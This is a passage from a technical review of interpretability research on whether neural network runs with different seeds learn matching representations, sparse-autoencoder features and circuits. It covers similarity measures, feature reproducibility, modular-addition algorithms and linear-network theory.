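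In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by enlarging the collection. With $k = 10$, the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. With $k = 1$, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The scores at 15 million items are still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for $k = 10$. But networks with the same representation would have the same nearest neighbours however large the collection was. When Koepke and colleagues instead set $k$ to 1% of the collection, enlarging the collection barely changed the overlap.

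Koepke and colleagues conclude that pictures and text share structure at the level of broad categories but not at a finer level. On this reading, the agreement that Gröger and colleagues called local was coarse too, because even the nearest 1% of items in a small collection are not very close. With a million items and $k = 10$, better language models also no longer matched the vision network more closely, though they did when the comparison used the nearest 1%.

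The overlap could have fallen because captions rarely mention details such as the angle of a car. So Koepke and colleagues had another model write a description of around 500 words for each of the million pictures. With these descriptions, the overlap was higher at every collection size but still fell as the collection grew.

Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to a change of scale, because with $k$ fixed, overlap in a larger collection measures agreement over shorter distances. Their reading is compatible with the previous one, and both imply that a neighbour overlap means little without the values of $k$ and $n$, and that the figure of 0.16 reflected a coarse match.

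### Why pairs of the same kind matter more

To check the measure, Koepke and colleagues also compared models that take the same kind of input, and found that a large collection doesn't by itself make the score collapse. Two OpenLLaMA language models, with 3 and 13 billion weights, had the same nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of inputs at every size of collection up to a million. For two vision networks of different sizes from one family, the figure was between 35% and 45%. As the collection grew, these scores fell by a factor of two at most, while the score for pictures and text fell by a factor of fifty.

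Comparing two runs of one model is a better guide to whether a swap of mechanism would be arbitrary than comparing a vision network with a language model. A vision network and a language model differ in their inputs, training data and objectives, so if they represent fine detail differently, that may only reflect the difference between pictures and words. Two runs of one model share the same data, architecture and loss, which are the conditions the argument from convergence relies on. The collapse in similarity between vision and language models is therefore strong evidence against the bolder forms of the Platonic hypothesis, but very little evidence against convergence between runs.

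Even the OpenLLaMA pair differs in size, however. Shi and colleagues made the closest comparison, using four pairs of Pythia models with 410 million weights that differed in their seeds. They increased the number of inputs from 256 to 16,384 with $k = 10$ and measured how fast the overlap fell:

| Type of pair | Change in overlap when the number of inputs doubles |
|---|---|
| Same language model, different seeds | falls by about 1% |
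| Two vision networks | falls by about 14% |
| Vision network and language model | falls by about 33% |
| Chance | falls by 50% |

In this small language model, runs with different seeds agree about as well over short distances as over longer ones. This is good evidence for the first step of the argument, at least for representations, but it comes from only four pairs of runs of one model, compared on ordinary captions. A score can also be stable without being high. The OpenLLaMA models agreed steadily, yet about four inputs in ten had different nearest neighbours in the two models.

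A low score between two runs isn't proof of different mechanisms either. Suppose the last layer of a network computes its answer from two units. Doubling the first unit's activation and halving the weights that read it leaves every output the same but changes the distances between the inputs' representations. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of very simple networks to compress and reconstruct their inputs, and found that under ordinary training the random starting weights determined such differences. None of 48 pairs of runs reached a CKA of 0.99, however much data they had. With a penalty on large weights, pairs reached it reliably once each run had about 4,000 examples.

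Agreement between runs may be more reliable in larger networks. Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on 250,000 pictures without the penalty, and all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours within the tolerance the researchers had set beforehand. They had predicted that agreement would be unreliable. Still, if a developer changes the training procedure partway through, CKA could drop for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour.

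### A procedure for comparing two runs

For someone who wants to know whether two runs, or two stages of one run, represent inputs alike, this work suggests the following:

1. **Fix the details first.** Choose the layers, the values of $k$ and the treatment of extreme activations before seeing any scores. Two runs of one architecture have corresponding layers, so there is usually no need to search for the best pair. If the result changes when extreme activations stay in, report that too.
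2. **Use both measures.** Neighbour overlap tests whether the same inputs count as similar, and CKA tests whether the overall arrangement is the same. If the overlap is high and CKA is low, the networks may have learned the same relations on different scales. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen when two simple networks learn from the same data with different objectives.
3. **Find the floor and the ceiling.** Shuffling gives the floor. If the inputs come in groups, such as frames from one video, shuffle in a way that keeps the groups together. For the ceiling, compare several runs that differ only in their seeds. A score of 0.6 between a model before and after further training is unremarkable if ordinary reruns also reach 0.6, and a sign of real change if they reach 0.9.
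4. **Vary the number of inputs.** Remove near-duplicates, which any two networks will match, and repeat the comparison with larger collections at the same $k$. A score that holds steady indicates agreement on fine distinctions, and one that falls quickly indicates agreement on broad categories. Always give $k$ and $n$ with the score.
5. **Choose inputs on which the networks could differ.** A thousand more examples of the training data improve the precision of the score but do not test anything new.

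The last step matters most for swaps of mechanism, because every similarity score depends on the inputs as well as the two networks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation combines a trained model with the inputs that a researcher gives it. For example, if one network encodes only shape and another encodes only colour, their tables of similarities for a set of red circles and blue squares are identical, and CKA is exactly 1. If blue circles and red squares are added so that all four kinds of picture are equally common, CKA is exactly 0, although neither network has changed.

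## Checking whether features and circuits recur across runs

To learn which properties of the input two networks both encode, and what the networks do with them, researchers pick out individual features and circuits in one network and look for counterparts in the other. A similarity score for a whole layer doesn't provide this information. The tools for finding features and circuits can give different results even when run twice on the same network, so researchers may miss a counterpart that exists.

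### Matching neurons

The simplest place to look for features is in neurons, the single units of a layer. Researchers feed the same text to two networks and pair each neuron in one with the neuron in the other whose activity correlates most closely with its own across tokens (words or pieces of words). Li and colleagues matched neurons in image-recognition networks in a similar way.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied the method to five runs of GPT-2 with different random seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so a neuron's best correlation with those in another run can be fairly high by chance. As a baseline, the researchers correlated each neuron with random mixtures of the other network's neurons. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation, averaged over the other four runs, exceeded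 this baseline by more than 0.5.

Only 1,253 neurons passed, a little over 1%. The share was similar in a small Pythia model and 4.16% in the small version of GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, but the neurons that passed tended to have good matches in all the other runs, not just one. Most also had a clear meaning. For example, one responded to medical text, and another lowered the probability that the next token would be a year.

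The runs could have learned the same features even though only a small share of their neurons match. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, because a network can encode more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. Two runs could therefore encode the same feature without either having one neuron dedicated to it, so a count of matching neurons is closer to a minimum for the number of shared features.

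### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to untangle these mixtures. It turns a layer's activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training pushes $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most of $z$ at zero, so each token is represented by a few active entries out of thousands. Each entry is a candidate feature, and its direction is the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. For the word "Paris", the active entries might include one for capital cities and one for France. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary.

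An autoencoder starts from random weights too, so it has a seed of its own. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model and the data fixed and changed only this seed. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one so as to make the total similarity as high as possible. A pair counted as shared if the two features pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in both the encoder and the decoder. (Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

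In Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. In Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one autoencoder's dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a clear meaning doesn't guarantee that a feature will recur.

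If a researcher compares two runs of a model using one autoencoder for each, and finds that 42% of the features match, that result is not evidence that the runs differ, because two autoencoders trained on the same run could give the same figure.

Small dictionaries are much more reproducible. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that an average of 93.3% of features matched when a 15-feature autoencoder was retrained five times. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features matched across seeds for a dictionary of 512 features, 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768, although the largest dictionary also allowed twice as many features to be active at once. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap, and that an older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total activity of its features, was more stable than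 the type that keeps a fixed number of the strongest ones.

### Separating the network from the tool

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured how much each source of variation contributes. They trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on every layer of Pythia-160M. For each feature, they searched for the feature whose activity over a million tokens correlated best with its own, first in new autoencoders for the same model, then in a Pythia model with a different seed, and finally in Mamba-130M, which has a different architecture. Mamba carries forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention heads, which let a transformer such as Pythia draw on particular earlier words.

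| What differs from the original | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The autoencoder's seed | 0.806 |
| The autoencoder and the model's seed | 0.725 |
| The autoencoder and the architecture | 0.681 |
| Random features in place of a real dictionary | almost always below 0.196 |

Changing only the autoencoder's seed lowered the average correlation from 1 to 0.806. Changing the model's seed as well lowered it by another 0.08, and switching to a different architecture lowered it by a further 0.04. These effects may not add up exactly, but they suggest that much of the apparent difference between runs comes from the autoencoder. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Over 60% of the features matched about as well in Mamba as in the other Pythia run.

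This is some of the best evidence that separate runs learn similar features. However, the test was lenient, because Wang and colleagues searched all the layers of the other model for each feature's best match and allowed several features to share the same match.

The average also doesn't show how much the scores varied with a feature's complexity. Features that respond to one particular word or punctuation mark matched almost perfectly, while most complex features scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Two runs may both have a feature for the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it, which lowers the correlation. A middling score could therefore mean either that the other run lacks the feature or that it has a slightly different version. For this reason, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that only one of the architectures had. Features related to honesty or deception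 are likely to be complex, so it is hard to tell whether they recur.

### Comparing whole sets of features

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the looser claim that the features of two models may have different directions but still be arranged similarly relative to one another. They paired features by their activity, as Wang and colleagues did, and compared the two sets of directions using scores unaffected by any overall rotation.

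One study compared features from the middle layers of two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. A score for how well weighted sums of one model's feature directions line up with weighted sums of the other's was 0.70, while random pairing of the features gave 0.009. A stricter score, which compares the distances between features, was only 0.195, though random pairing gave almost zero. A study by You and colleagues similarly found that networks agreed on which inputs were related but much less on how far apart they were.

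Some groups of related features also matched. In two small Pythia models, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairings within the group. But features for countries in two Gemma models did not match significantly better than chance.

Before computing the main scores, Lan and colleagues discarded feature pairs that responded mostly to punctuation or filler, pairs whose strongest examples had no keyword in common, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. This left only about 10% to 30% of the pairs. The high scores are good evidence that the models share a core of features, but they reveal little about the rest of the dictionaries because they cover only pairs already selected for being alike.

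A more practical test is whether one dictionary can serve several models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses a pair of adapters to translate each model's activations into a common space and back. It trained one dictionary, an autoencoder, in that space on activations from four model families, Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. It then replaced each model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. By this measure, the common dictionary was 93.8% to 98.8% as useful as dictionaries made for each model separately. It also reconstructed activations from a fifth model, OLMo, at least as well as those from the four families it was trained on. Some of this agreement may come from the adapters, which are meant to make the models comparable.

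### Why dictionaries disagree

Two autoencoders trained on the same model often learn different features, which is odd if models share so much. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared 96 autoencoders trained on a single layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a matching feature. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them, but few features were near that average. Many had a match in almost every autoencoder, and a smaller group had a match in almost none.

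Together, though, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the activations each time. Suppose a model stores the time of year as a position on a circle. One autoencoder might describe the circle with three directions, for January, May and September, and another with directions for March, July and November. Each direction in the second autoencoder is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the first, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the features match, even though both autoencoders describe the same circle. When a feature doesn't recur, the two autoencoders may therefore have divided up the same structure differently.

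Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing stable features from the autoencoder's reconstruction damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) seems to contradict this. Of the 50 most important features in a GPT-2 dictionary, 47 did not recur in dictionaries from other seeds. In five models whose activations vary mainly along one direction, the top 50 features had an average sharing rate of only 5% to 11%, compared with 47% to 63% for the full dictionaries. This is again because different autoencoders divide up the same thing differently, in this case the dominant direction.

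Both results can be true, because 50 features are a tiny part of a dictionary, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared large random samples. A feature may recur for reasons other than its importance, and one that doesn't recur can still be important.

### Matching only after a rotation

McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that features recur between runs, but only up to a rotation. Two runs could encode the same features at the same angles to one another, but with the whole arrangement rotated in one run. This rotation would not affect CKA, but a dictionary trained on one run would fail on the other.

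McCann tested this on nine runs of Pythia-70m and on a 104,000-weight toy model that checks whether brackets match. The measure was explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation. When McCann applied one Pythia run's dictionary to the other runs, the score was negative in every layer from the second block onward. After McCann applied the rotation that best aligned the two runs' activations, the same dictionary scored between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked statistically random.

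The test covered only two architectures, one of them a toy, and McCann notes that nobody has tried it on models with 10 billion weights or more. Reconstruction is also a weak test of whether features match. McCann's essay *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that random noise with the right averages and correlations scored between 0.94 and 0.98. The noise contained no features like those a language model learns, so a good score after rotation may mean only that the two sets of activations have similar overall statistics.

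Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Even before any rotation, the average feature matched one in the other run's dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 512 dimensions, the best match among several thousand random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.2. Autoencoders that started from the same random weights could match this closely if their directions moved little in training. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about a collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind, which all started from the same seed.

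McCann also applied a dictionary across two points of a single run, 140,000 steps apart. It failed there too, though a rotation partly restored it. The test covered only one layer of one model, and McCann calls it the most dubious part of the work. If the result holds more widely, a developer who monitors a feature during training would need to keep realigning the monitor even when the feature hadn't changed.

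### Common and rare features

The loss puts very little pressure on a network to learn a feature that helps with only one sentence in a million, so the seed might have more influence over whether and how a run learns it than it would for a feature that helps with every sentence. High average agreement between runs could then come mostly from common features. This matters for safety because some important situations, such as those that call for refusing a dangerous request, may be rare in the training data.

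Few measurements bear on this directly, and those that do conflict:

| Study | What varied | How often the recurring features were active |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | The model's seed | Less often than other neurons |
| Paulo and Belrose | The autoencoder's seed | Mixed |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | The autoencoder's seed | More often: 0.44% of tokens, against 0.18% for unstable features |

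Paulo and Belrose found that the most active features recurred in all their dictionaries and the least active recurred in none, but many unmatched features were more active than the average shared feature. The result for neurons isn't evidence that rare features recur better, because neurons that respond to a single clear thing are usually inactive, while those that respond to a jumble of things are often active.

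How often a feature is active is also not quite the same as how common the property it encodes is in the training data. A direct test would be to train several runs, sort properties by how often they occur in the data, and check which ones each run learned to encode. This would also require a tool that finds rare features reliably. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders capture only some of a model's features, and that the rare ones they miss may differ between models.

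The closest evidence from models trained with different seeds is about their outputs. Fehlauer and colleagues found that predictions for infrequent tokens differed more between seeds at the end of training than at the beginning. Predictions also diverged more for nouns, verbs and adjectives than for words such as "the" and "of". This fits the idea that runs differ more on rare things, but it doesn't show whether the runs had different features or used the same features differently.

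### Adding on a clock

Circuits are harder to compare than features because a researcher has to work out what each one computes, so much of the evidence comes from tasks small enough to understand completely. The best-studied of these tasks is clock arithmetic, which networks can solve with trigonometry.

You can add 3 hours to 10 o'clock on a 12-hour clock by adding angles. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The angles add up to 390 degrees, which is one full turn plus 30, or 1 o'clock.

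A network stores each number as a point on the circle, $(\cos x, \sin x)$ for an angle $x$. Here 10 becomes $(0.5, -0.87)$ and 3 becomes $(0, 1)$. It can add the angles by multiplying these coordinates:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y = 0.87,$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y = 0.5.$$

The point $(0.87, 0.5)$ is at 30 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by how close it lies to this point on the circle. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

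### One method for every group

Chughtai and colleagues found a version for any finite group that uses matrices in place of the points on the circle. Each operation in the group has a matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for doing one operation after the other. To combine operations $a$ and $b$, the network multiplies their matrices. For every possible answer $c$, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes $c$ and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is highest when $c$ equals the combination of $a$ and $b$, because undoing $c$ then leaves everything where it started.

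Most groups have several suitable sets of matrices, which mathematicians call representations (not to be confused with a network's activations). Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds for each, and concluded that all the networks used this method. For the group of 120 ways to reorder five objects, they used 50 seeds to see which sets of matrices the networks would learn.

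The most common choices were one set of 4 by 4 matrices and a set of single numbers, +1 or −1, that record only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. Some runs learned another 4 by 4 set or one of two 5 by 5 sets, and none learned the 6 by 6 set. Most runs used two sets, but some used more. Runs usually learned the single numbers first, probably because they are easy, but these numbers alone can't identify the right answer.

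The less common set of 4 by 4 matrices would have given better performance for the same total size of weights, so training didn't reliably find the most efficient option. A researcher who had studied many of these runs could list the circuits a new run might learn and estimate their odds, but couldn't predict which it would learn.

### The clock and the pizza

Chughtai and colleagues varied the group and the seed. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used only addition modulo 59 and made small changes to the network. A standard transformer used the method above, which they call the clock. A transformer whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight used a different method, the pizza.

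The pizza method replaces multiplication with averaging. For $10 + 3$ on the ordinary clock, the midpoint between the two points is $(0.25, 0.07)$. This lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1. The score for each possible answer $c$, where $z$ is the angle of $c$, is

$$\left|\cos\frac{x-y}{2}\right|\cos(x+y-z).$$

The clock's score is the same without the first factor, which is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. When two numbers are nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read:

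| Sum | Right answer | Clock's score for it | Pizza's score for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 6 | 11 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

For $1 + 7$, the pizza method gives every answer a score of zero because 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle. Networks make up for this by using several circles that order the numbers differently, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on the others.

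Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. In the network with fixed attention, the score for the right answer depended strongly on how far apart the two numbers were. The pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variation in each circle's scores, while the clock formula accounted for about 75%. When they reduced that network to one circle, it got only 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, while the clock network, also reduced to three circles, got 100%.

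When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the strength of attention or the width of the network, the network's method switched abruptly between the clock and pizza algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm at once, and others used methods without circles. So the same training data can lead to different algorithms after a small change in the setup. This weakens the second step of the argument from convergence, which assumes that another round of training is a search under the same pressures. The pressures may differ slightly, and that can be enough to produce a different algorithm.

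### One algorithm or two

Whether the clock and the pizza count as different algorithms depends on how much detail the comparison includes. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one method, related to the Chinese remainder theorem.

That theorem lets someone find a number from its remainders. A number between 0 and 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. The method works because 91 is 7 times 13.

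A clock with 59 hours can't be divided this way, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues found that the networks approximate the method anyway. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together when you count round the clock in steps of a certain size. Neurons with different step sizes pick out different groups, and the right answer is the number that best fits all the groups.

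They checked this in clock networks, pizza networks and plain networks without attention, with one to four layers. In many of these networks, they could replace the neurons with simple waves of this kind without losing accuracy, though the deeper layers of transformers needed more complicated waves.

They also proved why a few step sizes are enough. If a network picks $m$ of them at random for a clock with $n$ hours, then with probability at least $\rho$ the right answer beats every other answer by more than $\delta m$, provided that

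$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $n = 59$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is about 3.3, so four step sizes have at least an even chance of working with that margin. A clock with a hundred times as many hours needs only eight. This helps explain why different seeds end up with different circuits, because so many combinations of step sizes work that a run doesn't have to learn any particular one.

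The unification also bears on a dispute about Chughtai and colleagues' result. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues later analyzed networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and concluded that the networks didn't use the matrix method. Stander and colleagues found circuits that sort the operations into sets with something in common, such as all the reorderings that put the same object first. McCracken and colleagues regard these as an exact version of the approximate sets in modular addition, and conjecture that networks use such sets for every task of this kind. But they tested only modular addition, so this is still a conjecture for most other mathematical groups.

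A shared description at this level predicts the right answer to every sum but leaves out differences that can matter. It fits clock and pizza networks equally well. Yet when Zhong and colleagues reduced networks to a single circle, the pizza network failed on numbers that were far apart, and the clock network did not fail in this way. A developer who compresses a model or deletes parts of it could expose a difference that did not show in the intact model.

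### Circuits in language models

Induction heads are one case of a circuit recurring in larger models. Wang and colleagues looked for the same ability in Mamba, which has no attention heads. They swapped in activations from slightly altered texts, one part of the model at a time, and checked which swaps changed its prediction. When Mamba reads "the cat sat down", it combines "cat" and "sat" and stores them at "down", one word later than necessary. It retrieves them when "cat" appears again. The algorithm is the same as in a transformer, but the parts and the timing differ. Wang and colleagues note that they had no numerical measure of how similar the circuits were.

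Other circuits vary between families of models. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examines how language models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights decide which of two numbers is larger. Qwen models of different sizes used much the same circuit, in which a few attention heads supplied the relevant information. In other families, that information appeared much earlier and was spread over many parts. Sun and Toneva likewise found that GPT-2 and Pythia models were similar within each family but not between the two.

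Models from one family usually have similar architectures and training data, so these comparisons can't show which of the two makes their circuits alike. They also don't include the same model trained from different seeds.

Models can also share some aspects of a computation but not others. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compares how language models handle computer code, and finds that a DeepSeek model represents the code's structure in early layers and a Qwen model in late ones. The paper argues that the question of universality has no single yes-or-no answer, since models may have the same concepts in different places.

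Tools for finding circuits also introduce variation, as tools for finding features do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran an automatic circuit search in five Pythia models under five conditions, with three draws for each. Of the connections found under only one condition, 87% to 93% appeared in just one of the three draws, whereas 57% to 82% of those found under all five conditions appeared in every draw. Used alone, this common core gave the correct word 0.72 to 1.07 times the probability that the full circuit did. Much of the apparent variety was therefore noise around a stable core, so comparing two runs using a single search of each would overstate how much they differed.

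### Tasks with no unfamiliar inputs

The arithmetic studies can't test networks on off-distribution inputs, and more seeds or larger clocks wouldn't change that. A clock with 59 hours allows only 3,481 pairs of numbers, and the group of 120 reorderings allows only 14,400. Researchers can train on some of the pairs and test on the others, but the test pairs come from the same finite table. A network built for the 59-hour clock has no way to receive a sixtieth number.

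A complete table makes a network easier to analyze. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues used every possible input to confirm that part of the pizza network doubles the angle. But two circuits can also give the same answer on every possible input. If a network used the clock method halfway through training and the pizza method at the end, and got every sum right both times, checking its answers could not reveal the change of mechanism. The change would also do no harm as long as the network stayed intact.

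These studies are therefore only weak evidence on whether a swap could be dangerous, as the variety of circuits suggests, or would be safe, as the common algorithm behind them suggests. Language models have no complete table, because people constantly give them sentences nobody has written before.

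## Whether a match on familiar inputs implies a match on new ones

Researchers can compare two language models on only a tiny sample of the sentences people will later give them. The fourth step of the argument from convergence assumes that a match on the sample carries over to the rest. This assumption can fail even for a network with three weights.

### A network with one hidden unit

The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and one hidden unit. The input weights are 1 and $c$, and the output weight is 1, so the hidden activation $h$ and the output $\hat y$ are

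$$h = x_1 + c\,x_2, \qquad \hat y = h.$$

In the training data, the second input is always 0 and the right answer $y$ is always $x_1$. The network therefore gets every training example right, whatever $c$ is. Suppose one run ends with $c = 0.5$ and another with $c = -2$:

| Input | Like the training data? | Output with $c = 0.5$ | Output with $c = -2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | yes | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | yes | 3 | 3 |
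| (3, 1) | no | 3.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | no | 0.5 | −2 |

On inputs like the training data, the networks' hidden activations are identical, so CKA and neighbour overlap are both exactly 1. Calibrating these scores or adding more data of the same kind would not change them. But on the input (0, 1), each network outputs its own value of $c$.

Training doesn't settle the matter. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope for $c$ is

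$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = (\hat y - y)\,x_2 = 0,$$

so plain gradient descent leaves $c$ at its starting value, which depends on the seed. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If the fraction is 0.1%, $c$ falls to 37% of its starting value after 1,000 steps and to less than 0.01% after 10,000. The other two weights shrink only slightly, because the loss pushes them back.

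Weight decay makes the runs converge, but it also invalidates tests done earlier in training. If a developer tested the input (0, 1) halfway through training without weight decay, the output would be the same at the end, though it would differ in another run. Weight decay brings the output close to 0 in every run by the end, so the halfway result no longer holds. The activations and outputs on the training data would hardly change in the meantime, so monitoring them would not reveal the change.

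The second input doesn't have to be 0 for this to happen. Let $x_1$ be 1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and let $x_2$ be 1 for red and −1 for blue. If every training picture is a red circle or a blue square, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and any input weights that add up to 1 give the right answer. Weights of (1, 0) sort by shape and (0, 1) by colour. Gradient descent always moves both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them keeps its initial value, which depends on the seed. Weight decay brings both to about 0.5, and the network then outputs 0 for a blue circle, halfway between "circle" and "square". All runs would therefore agree, but they would sort by neither shape nor colour alone. The networks that Scimeca and colleagues trained favoured colour instead of weighting both features equally, so larger networks have biases that this simple model leaves out.

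Real data seldom leave out a possibility completely, but including it very rarely has nearly the same effect as leaving it out. Suppose that one training example in a million is (0, 1), with 0 as the right answer, and that the step size is 0.1. Without weight decay, $c$ would take about seven million steps to halve.

### Four kinds of solution

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case for linear networks with two layers of weights, $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$. They sort the directions in which an input can vary into three groups:

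- **relevant** directions, which vary in the training data and affect the right answer;
- **irrelevant** directions, which vary in the training data but don't affect the right answer;
- **unobserved** directions, which the training data never contain.

In the one-unit network, the first input is relevant and the second is unobserved. An input that varied at random and had no effect on the answer would be irrelevant.

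Many different sets of weights reach the lowest possible training loss. Braun and colleagues distinguish four classes of these solutions by what else they minimise. The table applies each class to a one-unit network with input weights $b$ and $c$ and output weight $a$. The network's only training example is the input (1, 0), for which the correct output is 1.

| Solution | What it also minimises | One-unit network | Similarities among training inputs | Response to unobserved directions |
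|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | $ab = 1$, any $c$ | free | free |
| Least-squares | the overall map $W_2W_1$ | $ab = 1$, $c = 0$ | free | zero |
| Minimum representation-norm | hidden activations and output weights | $a = b = \pm 1$, any $c$ | fixed by the data | free |
| Minimum weight-norm | all the weights | $a = b = \pm 1$, $c = 0$ | fixed by the data | zero |

Two networks can have matching representations on the training data and still behave differently on new inputs. For example, two minimum representation-norm networks have identical similarities between training examples, but they can respond quite differently to new inputs. Matching behaviour doesn't imply matching representations either, since two least-squares networks give the same output for every possible input, but their representations may have little in common.

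With more hidden units, a network can produce the same outputs from a much wider range of hidden representations. For a task in which a network places items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant, without changing any output. In a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, they arranged the activations for 1,024 digits into a picture of two elephants, and the network still classified every training image as before.

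They then asked what could push networks towards matching representations, and considered two kinds of noise. If the inputs are noisy, the network multiplies the noise by its overall map, and the expected loss rises by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared entries. In the one-unit network, noise in the second input reaches the output multiplied by $ac$, so robustness to it requires $c = 0$. But you can double the input weights and halve the output weight without changing the overall map. Robustness to input noise therefore fixes the response to unobserved directions and leaves the representations free.

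Noise in the weights has the opposite effect. An error in an output weight does damage in proportion to the hidden activation it multiplies, and an error in an input weight does damage in proportion to the output weight that follows. With $P$ training examples and suitably scaled noise, the part of the expected loss that depends on the weights is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2\right),$$

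where $X$ holds the training inputs. Only the minimum representation-norm solutions make this as small as possible, so robustness to noise in the weights fixes the similarities among the training inputs. It doesn't fix $c$, because the second input is 0 throughout training and multiplies any error in $c$ by 0.

Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure towards this kind of robustness may explain why separate networks, and even brains, arrive at similar representations. If so, networks could converge because of a pressure that does not by itself affect how they respond to unobserved directions, which would seriously weaken the fourth step of the argument from convergence. They also prove that, in these linear networks, nothing about the error on a second data set can be inferred from the hidden activations on the training data.

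These results show which solutions exist, but training may reach only some of them. If all the weights start close to zero, $c$ starts and stays close to zero, and ordinary runs might differ very little. However, the distinction between input noise and weight noise did carry over to nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues altered digit-recognition networks from eight random starts without changing their outputs on the training data. Adding weights in unobserved directions made the networks more sensitive to noise in the inputs but not in the weights. Rescaling units, duplicating them or adding idle ones made them more sensitive to noise in the weights but not in the inputs.

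### What matching representations do guarantee

A match in representations still has consequences for behaviour on the inputs where it holds. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, count two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ as similar if neither contains any information about the input $X$ that the other lacks:

$$I(X; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = I(X; Z_1 \mid Z_2) = 0.$$

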